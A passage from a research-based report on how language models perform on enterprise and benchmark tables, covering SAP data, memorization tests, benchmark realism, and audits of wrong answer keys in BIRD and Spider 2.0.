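| Original SportsTables | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| More columns | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Abbreviated names | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| More empty cells | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Values turned into codes | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| All four changes | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| SAP customer's tables | 0.24 | 0.04 |

When names were included, the four changes lowered the score by 0.49, almost three-quarters of the 0.67 gap between SportsTables and SAP. The altered tables were still about sport, so most of the gap can arise without unfamiliar business content. GPT-4o mini scored 0.08 on the altered tables and 0.07 on the real SAP ones, so for that model the changes reproduced nearly the whole gap.

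The split is approximate, partly because GPT-4o generated the extra columns and abbreviations and was also the model tested. Abbreviating a heading also removes context, since a reader may no longer know what the column means. Some of the 0.49 is therefore due to missing context rather than mess.

Extra columns lowered scores most when the model could see the names. On the real SAP data too, all four models scored higher when the team showed them fewer columns of a table. The length of the answer is part of the problem, because a model labelling a wide table has to list many labels in the right order, and the models sometimes returned the wrong number. When the team split the SAP tables into groups of ten columns, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.46. It reached 0.52 when the team asked about one named column at a time and showed the full table each time, but this cost $53.85 instead of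 $4.37. Even that score was far below the 0.91 on SportsTables.

When every cell in the SAP tables was blank but the names were still there, the models scored about as well as they did with the cells filled in, so they must have relied almost entirely on the names.

Mess also matters in work that is closer to a company's daily business. Bodensohn and colleagues asked models whether a bank payment settled a given invoice, using records modelled on those in a real system. With clean records and one invoice per payment, GPT-4o scored 0.97 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.99. The team then added difficulties one after another:

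- With typical errors in amounts, reference numbers and names, GPT-4o fell to 0.80 and Llama to 0.95.
- With payments that cover several invoices, or invoices paid in parts, they fell to 0.64 and 0.81.
- With each invoice spread over three tables, they fell to 0.58 and 0.72.

In one example of a combined payment, a customer called Silver Systems owes 43.63 and 145.22, and a transfer of 188.85 arrives from "Silver Sys". Combined payments mostly led the models to miss matches. In the version with combined payments, GPT-4o was right almost every time it reported a match, but it found only 47% of the matches.

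Slightly changing company names, such as from "Kim & Lee Technologies" to "KL Technologies", cut GPT-4o's score on otherwise clean records from 0.97 to 0.57. Reducing the amount by up to ten cents had no effect. Since the models did so well on the clean records, business data is not in itself hard for them.

Longer inputs also lowered the accuracy of a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, when it had to merge two companies' customer lists in a single step. Its accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.71 with 50 customers, depending on the instructions, and between 0.13 and 0.23 with 200. With 300 customers, it declined to do the task.

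### Missing business context

SAP's customers can add their own columns and tables, often without documenting them. In the annotation task, GPT-4o scored 0.03 on these columns and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.15.

To test what the models already knew, the team gave them only a table's name and asked for its columns, using 1,000 standard SAP tables and 1,000 that a customer had defined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score was 0.23 on standard columns that occur in at least ten tables. On customer-defined columns it was 0.00, however common the column. SAP publishes documentation of its standard tables, and the models had evidently learned some of it, so the low annotation scores are harder to attribute to a lack of exposure.

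Supplying missing context helped in a test by Bodensohn and colleagues, but most translations were still wrong. Four models translated 200 requests into SIGNAL, an SAP query language that resembles SQL but has far fewer users. With brief instructions, no model got more than 7% right. With three example queries, the best result was 29%. Adding the full documentation raised the best result to 35%, but GPT-4o dropped from 27% to 20%, partly because it confused column names in the documentation with those in the request.

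Many of the remaining errors came from following SQL conventions. SIGNAL requires a query to group or sort by a column's number, whereas SQL also accepts its name. GPT-4o kept using names despite instructions not to, which caused 50 of its 75 syntax errors. This is good evidence that frequent exposure to one language can interfere with a model's use of a similar one, even when the rules are in the prompt. An agent that can run its queries would probably catch many of these errors, because the system rejects them.

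Newer models can also recover some missing context themselves. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tested 15 models on a company's text-to-SQL project with some requirements withheld. The strongest uncovered more than 80% of the withheld requirements, but only a quarter of all attempts to deliver a system met all three acceptance criteria.

### Memorized tables and new ones

A model may have memorized a particular table, or it may only have learned patterns common to tables of that kind. Both can raise its score on public data, but detecting them requires different tests.

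#### Remembering a particular table

Bordt found that GPT-4 could reproduce two classic datasets in full from memory, one on iris flowers and one on wines. To test whether memorization affects scores, Bordt disguised the data with changes such as altering digits that don't matter for the answer, rewording the headings and rounding the numbers. The models then had to predict one column from the others, for instance whether a passenger on the *Titanic* survived.

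Accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on memorized datasets and did not change noticeably on new ones. On the *Titanic* data, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 96% to 82% after changes to a few digits and to the passengers' names and ID numbers. These changes left the underlying problem the same, so memorization is the most likely cause of the drop.

Replacing the headings with X1, X2 and so on, and rescaling the numbers, lowered accuracy on almost all the datasets, including new ones. The models had been using general knowledge, such as what a person's age or education suggests about income. A company table with cryptic headings also takes away this advantage, even if no model has ever memorized a similar table.

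Demiralp and colleagues found possible signs that GPT-4 had memorized parts of Spider, a database benchmark. They asked it to write SQL queries without showing it the databases, then checked which tables it used. GPT-4 chose exactly the right tables for 42% of a sample of 37 Spider questions, but for none of 37 questions about a private university database. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 must have seen Spider in training, but Spider's table names are plain enough that a model could guess some of them from the question.

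Silvestri and colleagues found that testing whether a model can recite data fails to detect earlier exposure to that data in smaller and open models. Exposure can be easier to detect in strong models. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), GPT-4o was shown a few rows of a public dataset on heart disease and correctly supplied headings such as `RestingECG`.

#### New tables of a familiar kind

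Testing a model on new tables from a familiar source helps show how much its score depends on having memorized particular tables. *CHORUS* did this with GPT-3.5, using seven tables that appeared on the US government site Data.gov after the model's training had ended. The F1 score was 0.857 on these tables and 0.865 on the public benchmark. Kayali and Tatbul cite this result as evidence that memorized answers do not explain the Goby gap, but seven tables are too few to settle the matter.

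In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025, after the models were trained. Six open models wrote short statements about each table, such as which team had the highest score. The researchers compared the results with those on an older Wikipedia benchmark that had been available during training. One set of 100 new tables had the same mix of topics as the older benchmark, with 73 tables about sport. A second set of 200 had equal numbers on sport, politics, culture and other subjects.

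| Tables | Average automatic score | Errors that people marked in 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Older benchmark | 82.4 | 539 |
| New tables, same topics | 80.9 | 444 |
| New tables, even mix of topics | 76.8 | 480 |

(The automatic scores are for all six models, when the researchers chose the kind of statement. The error counts cover four models and 50 tables from each set.)

No model's automatic score fell by a statistically significant amount when the topics were matched. The larger drop appeared only when the mix of topics also changed. People marked fewer errors on the new tables than on the old ones, and their judgment deserves more weight because the automatic score correlated with it at only 0.11.

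The models tended to write simpler statements about the new tables, such as "France is in qualifying group D", which leave less room for error, so the lower error count does not mean that new tables are easier. Some new pages could also be translations of older articles, though the team found only one. FreshTab is fairly good evidence that models can describe a new Wikipedia table about as well as an old one.

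Testing a model on newer tables does not test it on unfamiliar kinds of table, because a table of football results from 2025 looks much like one from 2015. In *Making Table Understanding Work in Practice*, Hulsebos, Dillig and colleagues (2021) describe how a company's data can differ more deeply from training data. A familiar type of column may contain unfamiliar values, or a familiar-looking column may mean something else. In the shop database, a model might take `st` for "street" or "state" when it stands for "status".

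The clearest evidence that the match between training and test tables matters comes from DoDuo, an older, more specialized system trained to label columns. In *CHORUS*, the version of DoDuo trained on VizNet scored 0.876 on new VizNet columns, while the version trained on Wikipedia tables scored 0.440 on the same columns. The two versions used different names for some column types, and the researchers had to match these by hand, which may have lowered the second version's score. GPT-3.5 scored 0.891 without task-specific training. General language models are trained on a much wider range of data, so they probably depend less on a close match between training and test tables.

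### Prediction models on SAP's data

*Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (Kim, Schambach and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by SAP researchers, covers far more company data but tests a different kind of model. Tabular predictors estimate a missing value from the other values in a row; they do not answer questions in words or write queries. For example, given past sales records that show which provisional figures later changed, such a model could predict whether Dogwood's figure will change.

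Some recent predictors are foundation models for tables. One of the best known, TabPFN, is trained on computer-generated tables. Given a real table with known outcomes, it then predicts the outcomes for new rows without further training. A random forest, a much older method, builds many decision trees from the real table itself and combines their predictions.

Kim and colleagues compared 557 internal SAP tasks with 276 public ones. The internal tasks come from areas such as manufacturing, sales and supply chains. They contain more text and codes, more repeated values, and outcomes with more categories, some of them rare. Their data also differs more between the training and test rows.

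The team ranked the predictors on the internal tasks and on 260 of the public ones. It left out 16 public industrial tasks because they were too few for a separate ranking. TabPFN-2.5 and a similar model, TabICLv2, were among the leaders on public data. On SAP's data, both fell behind a random forest with default settings. ConTextTab, which uses a small language model to interpret text in cells, did very well on SAP's data and slightly less well on the public tasks.

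TabPFN learned from artificial tables, so memorized public data cannot explain why it did better on the public tasks. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier version. It also found that all five papers it reviewed on prediction with language models used public datasets without checking whether the models had already seen them. TabPFN's gap more likely comes from the form of SAP's data and from the years researchers have spent improving their methods on public benchmarks. ConTextTab learned from real public tables and still did well on private ones, so training on public data does not necessarily hurt performance on private data.

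The ranking warrants some caution because Schambach also co-wrote the paper on ConTextTab, which SAP publishes, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on SAP's internal data. The team used default data preparation, which may have disadvantaged predictors designed mainly for numbers. They also selected the 557 tasks from a sample of 2,000 by keeping those on which a basic predictor did reasonably well but not almost perfectly, which could favour models that resemble that predictor.

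Kim and colleagues also describe problems that a better predictor alone would not solve. Material number 1000023 may be a turbine in one customer's records and a cardboard box in another's. A column called "Quantity" may mix pieces, tons and hours. If the units are in another table, a model that receives only the table with the quantities cannot determine whether an entry of 5 is a larger amount than an entry of 3.

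## How well the benchmarks represent real tables and how reliable their answers are

Outsiders cannot use SAP's internal data, so most researchers test models on public benchmarks. Scores on web, spreadsheet and relational tables are worth comparing only if the tables resemble real ones and the reference answers are right. In September 2026, Gomm and colleagues reviewed the tables and questions of 23 benchmarks, and several other teams have checked the answers in text-to-SQL benchmarks for mistakes.

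### Where the tables come from

The benchmarks with the most tables tend to have the smallest and simplest ones, as some examples from the review show:

| Source | Benchmarks, with number of tables | Size of individual tables |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | NQ-Tables (169,898), MultiTableQA (59,307), Open-WikiTable (24,680) | Nearly all have fewer than 10 columns, and few have more than a few hundred rows |
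| Databases | Spider (1,056), BIRD (611) | Some have hundreds of thousands of rows |
| Data files from GitHub, Kaggle or scientific studies | DA-Code (1,733), KramaBench (1,636), InfiAgent-DABench (67) | The widest range of both rows and columns |

The review's counts add up to about 315,000 tables, of which about 274,000 (87%) are in the six benchmarks that use only Wikipedia. Some tables are counted more than once because a few benchmarks reuse tables from others. MMTU, with three-quarters of its tables from the web, is therefore fairly typical.

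Gomm and colleagues attribute these differences mostly to where researchers got their tables. Wikipedia has huge numbers of tables on many subjects, but people made them for display, so the benchmarks that cover the most subjects have the least realistic tables. Researchers also tend to clean their data, and only a few benchmarks, including BIRD and KramaBench, deliberately keep it messy.

The benchmark TACO comes closest to combining a large number of tables with realistic content. It uses about 13,000 tables from government data portals, but cleans and reorganizes them into databases. KramaBench keeps raw scientific files in several formats, but it has only 104 questions.

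None of the 23 benchmarks lists workbooks as its source. This is partly because the team's seven keyword searches used terms such as "text-to-sql" and "table retrieval" but not "spreadsheet", and because the team left out tasks whose output is a finished file instead of an answer. Most of the spreadsheet benchmarks described earlier would have fallen outside the review.

The reviewed papers on text-to-SQL, table question answering and data analysis agents cite papers on their own topic about six times as often as papers on the other two. This division among researchers may help explain why they so rarely ask the same questions about tables from different sources.

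The uneven coverage makes the effect of table size very hard to separate from the effect of source. A researcher could compare Wikipedia tables with database tables of the same size, but hardly any Wikipedia tables are as large as a database table of 100,000 rows.

### What the questions give away and what they leave out

Many benchmark questions assume inside knowledge of the data. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) gives examples such as the column heading `first_name`, the order number "#A729-T" and "the country information table".

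The 2026 review counts two other kinds of question as insufficiently specified. "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" doesn't specify the years or months, though a sensible choice would still give a useful answer. "What is the average temperature?" doesn't even specify a place.

To measure both problems, Gomm and colleagues took up to 500 questions from each of 18 benchmarks and had language models judge them. GPT-5 mini checked each question five times for references to columns, private values and files, and the majority verdict counted. GPT-5 then checked whether each question made five things clear: its subject, the period, the place or field, what the person wants to know, and how to calculate it. A question counted as sufficiently specified only if it passed all five, although the judge could assume that an undated question was about the most recent data.

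These are the results that the review gives in figures:

| Benchmark | Source | Questions that give something away (%) | Questions with several readings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Tables | Wikipedia | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| FeTaQA | Wikipedia | 0.4 | 47.4 |
| InfiAgent-DABench | GitHub | 70.0 | More than 50 |
| DABstep | Financial data | 78.4 | More than 50 |
| TOPBench | Kaggle | 85.0 | More than 50 |

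In the other 13 benchmarks, too, more than half of the questions can be read in several ways. The two exceptions both use Wikipedia tables, but web tables don't guarantee clear questions, since several benchmarks above 50%, such as Open-WikiTable and TableBench, also use Wikipedia tables.

The judges' verdicts are fairly reliable. An expert agreed with 89% of their verdicts on whether a question reveals inside knowledge and 95% of those on whether it is clear. The 95% is probably a little too high, because the expert corrected the model's labels instead of starting from scratch. People also disagree about what counts as inside knowledge. In the 2025 study, two experts agreed on 80% of the questions.

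A more serious limitation is that the judge saw only the question. It was told to imagine a researcher who has every table in the world but cannot ask for clarification. By that standard, "How much did the northern shops sell in March?" is unclear because it doesn't specify the company or the year. Anyone with the shop database open would know both. The percentages therefore overstate the ambiguity in benchmarks like BIRD and Spider, which specify the database. Only 6 of the 23 benchmarks require a system to search a whole collection for the right table.

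Some questions remain ambiguous even when the model has the right database. For instance, it may be unclear whether to return a person's name or ID. More than half of the 23 benchmarks score at least some answers by exact match, so a model can be marked wrong for a reasonable choice.

### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark's answer key is the reference query or result that it treats as correct. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited the 498 different questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's public development set, and the 121 questions in the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0 that have a public reference query.

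An agent using OpenAI's o3 examined every question, running its own queries to test the reference query step by step. Two people then independently checked each problem it reported, and all four team members discussed any disagreement. The team also looked for similar mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they included errors that the company Arcwise had found in an earlier audit.

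| Problem | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query misuses the data or its columns | 152 | 44 | A join duplicates rows and the query counts them all |
| The query does not match the question | 77 | 37 | The question says "more than 100" and the query includes 100 |
| The question has several readings | 78 | 18 | Two tables have a column called "Diagnosis" |
| The outside knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | A patient's age ignores whether the birthday has passed |
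| Questions with at least one problem | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) | |

One Spider 2.0 question asks for daily weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. Snowflake's `ST_POINT` function takes the longitude first, but the reference query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, so it searches near latitude 51.5 and longitude 26.75, in northern Ukraine. A model that correctly writes `ST_POINT(51.5, 26.75)` will get a result that doesn't match the reference query's.

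#### Errors that do not change the score

An error in a question or query does not always lead to a wrong score. One BIRD question asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The reference query instead uses enrolment from kindergarten to grade 12. But the hint supplied with the question contains the same mistake, so a model that follows it will produce the reference answer and pass.

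A faulty query can also return the right result by luck. Another BIRD reference query finds the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix by sorting lap times stored as text. Text sorting puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes because 1 comes before 2, so the query would pick a 2-minute lap as slower than an 11-minute one. The database had no lap that exposed this fault, so Jin and Zhu added a fictional driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes to make queries with the same fault fail.

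*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) measures how often faulty queries pass as correct during model training. When queries were checked only by comparing their results, the false positive rate averaged 32.8%. Scoring errors can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

The share of keys that would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong must therefore be lower than 52.8%. Zhu and Choi tested on a corrected version of Mini-Dev that keeps the original questions and hints and changes only incorrect reference queries, 80 of the 498 (16%). If all 80 original queries gave wrong results, a perfect system would score about 84% on the original version.

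Spider 2.0 shows the difference even more clearly. If 62.8% of its keys rejected correct answers, a system that was always right would score only about 37%, but the top score on Lei and colleagues' leaderboard is 90.3%. Many of the problems probably don't affect which results pass, and later corrections, or tuning systems to the published results, may have raised the score. The 121 audited questions may also not be typical of all 547.

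#### Why audits disagree

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) report in *SALUS* that estimates of the share of BIRD's development questions with errors range from 7% to more than 50%. Some researchers count only wrong queries as errors, while others also count ambiguous questions. Zhou and colleagues checked 200 random BIRD questions by hand and found errors in 34%.

They then built an automatic method, also called SALUS. Four models from different companies each write a query for every question. If the models' results agree with each other but not with the key, the key may be wrong. The method combines this evidence with simpler clues, such as whether the query for a "how many" question counts something. It also learns which models are most reliable on each kind of query. On 298 questions with hand-checked labels, its F1 score for finding errors was 0.92.

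SALUS puts the error rate at about 37% for BIRD's development set and 27% for Spider's. If each of the four models were right 65% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all four were wrong and agreed would be at most $0.35^4$, or 1.5%. But the models probably share some mistakes because they learned from similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

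### Scores and rankings after correction

Jin and Zhu also tested how much the errors matter. They took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them, usually changing the reference query and sometimes the question or the hint. They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions.

Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. The changes ranged from a drop of 7% to a rise of 31%, relative to the original score:

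| System | Original score (%) | Corrected score (%) | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62 | 81 | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 | 52 | Fell by one place | |

Other systems moved further in the ranking. MAC-SQL rose from 14th place to 5th, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from 2nd to 11th. Systems moved five places on average.

CHESS gained points because many of its correct answers had been marked wrong. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference query turned a fail into a pass, and in 11 of them CHESS's query matched the corrected one. In five of the 12, the original reference query had counted duplicates. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake as the annotators on two questions, and it lost those points when the reference queries were corrected.

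A model can learn mistakes from its training data. Zhu and Choi checked 2,500 of BIRD's training questions and found something to correct in 61% of them. A large Qwen3 model trained on the corrected questions had 11% to 16% higher accuracy on corrected versions of Mini-Dev than the same model trained on BIRD's original data.

The 16 systems' ranking on the original 100-question sample was a poor guide to their ranking on the corrected version. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The sample was fairly representative, since the correlation between rankings on its original version and on the full development set was 0.85. With only 16 systems, the true correlation between the original and corrected rankings could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, but even 0.7 would mean that many systems change places.

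In the corrected ranking, a difference of a few points on 100 questions can easily be chance. The team also revised each question until they agreed with the o3-based reviewer. This process may favour systems that interpret questions as o3 does.

### How a wrong key changes a score

A wrong key penalizes a correct answer and rewards anyone who makes the same mistake. Suppose that a share *w* of the keys are wrong. If a system correctly answers a share *a* of the questions with sound keys, and makes the same mistake as the key on a share *m* of the others, its measured score is

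$$S = (1-w)\,a + w\,m$$

If the answer key is wrong for 20 of 100 questions, even a perfect system would score only 80%. If System A answers 90% of all the questions correctly and never makes the same mistakes as the annotators, its measured score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

System B correctly answers 85% of the questions whose keys are right and repeats the annotators' mistake on half of the others. It scores 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 78%, so it appears to be 6 points better than A. If all the keys were right, A would score 90%. B would lose the 10 points it got for repeating mistakes and could gain at most 10 from the other questions with faulty keys, so it would score at most 78%.

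The two effects can partly cancel out in a total score. In the test of 16 systems, corrections changed an average of 16.4 fails per system to passes and 8.0 passes to fails. The average score rose by only 8.4 points, although about 24 of the 100 verdicts per system changed.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that BIRD's development set cannot reliably rank two systems that score within about 5 points of each other. By that estimate, the top system is not clearly better than any of the next 20.

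### Later corrections

Both teams have repeatedly corrected their benchmarks. The BIRD team released a cleaner development set in September 2023, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.4% to 49.2%. In July 2025, it announced significant updates to Mini-Dev (BIRD, 2025). Jin and Zhu audited an earlier version, so the 52.8% figure may no longer apply.

The largest review came in November 2025. According to BIRD (2025), five doctoral researchers, helped by engineers and master's students, led a check of every development question. They clarified questions, shortened hints and repaired queries. But when Zhou and colleagues looked up the 68 errors from their sample of 200 questions, 47 remained, or 23.5% of the sample compared with 34% before.

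Scores on the revised set are still moderate, at 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64.0% for GPT-5.1. Zhu and Choi report 93.8% on a fully corrected Mini-Dev for their specially trained version of the open model Kimi-K2.6. The questions and methods differ, so the gap does not measure the remaining errors. Zhu and Choi call their result human-level because people scored 93.0% on BIRD, but those people took the uncorrected test and might well have done better with correct answer keys.

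According to Lei and colleagues, the Spider 2.0 team rewrote ambiguous questions in July 2025. Jin and Zhu used the August version, so the problems they found remained after this update. The maintainers fixed the scoring program and updated reference queries in October 2025.

Some answer keys go out of date because the database keeps changing. EmergenceAI's *Spider2-E*, a corrected version from 2026, drops 23 of the 547 questions in the Snowflake version. The owners had withdrawn the data for three of them, and the data for most of the others had changed since the maintainers saved the answers. The answer to one question about revenue had gone from 4,659.15 to 32,785.17. EmergenceAI also fixed the year at 2025 in a reference query that calculated ages from the current date, because its results would have changed every year.

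This problem affects benchmarks that query live databases much more than those that store a fixed copy of each table, as benchmarks built on Wikipedia tables usually do. A model that queries a live database correctly can still fail because it is tested later.

### How unequal errors affect a comparison of sources

If one source has more wrong keys than another, the difference can create a gap in scores or hide a real one. The examples below use the formula above and assume that the model never makes the same mistake as a wrong key:

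| Example | Source | True accuracy (%) | Wrong keys (%) | Measured score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | Web | 90 | 5 | 85.5 |
| | Database | 90 | 25 | 67.5 |
| Hidden gap | Web | 90 | 25 | 67.5 |
| | Database | 75 | 10 | 67.5 |

If 16% of answer keys are wrong, as the corrected queries in BIRD Mini-Dev suggest, a model that is truly 90% accurate would score about 76%. That 14-point loss is more than half the 25-point gap between GPT-5's MMTU scores on Wikipedia questions and on text-to-SQL. But MMTU combines several SQL datasets and its makers removed some faulty questions, so wrong answer keys could have a much smaller effect there.

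Web table benchmarks also have errors in their answer keys. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) describes cases in WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables, where two very different models gave the same answer but the key had another. After people corrected the clear mistakes, every model tested scored higher. Checking where models agree with each other but not with the key mostly finds errors that had lowered their scores, so it does not give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

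Error rates for database benchmarks may be high partly because auditors have checked BIRD and Spider many times and can run the queries to test them. The experts who checked 400 SpreadsheetBench tasks also removed some easy ones, so higher scores on that subset cannot be credited to better answer keys alone. Nobody can say how much of a score gap between web, spreadsheet and database benchmarks comes from the answer keys without an audit that applies the same definition of an error to all three.
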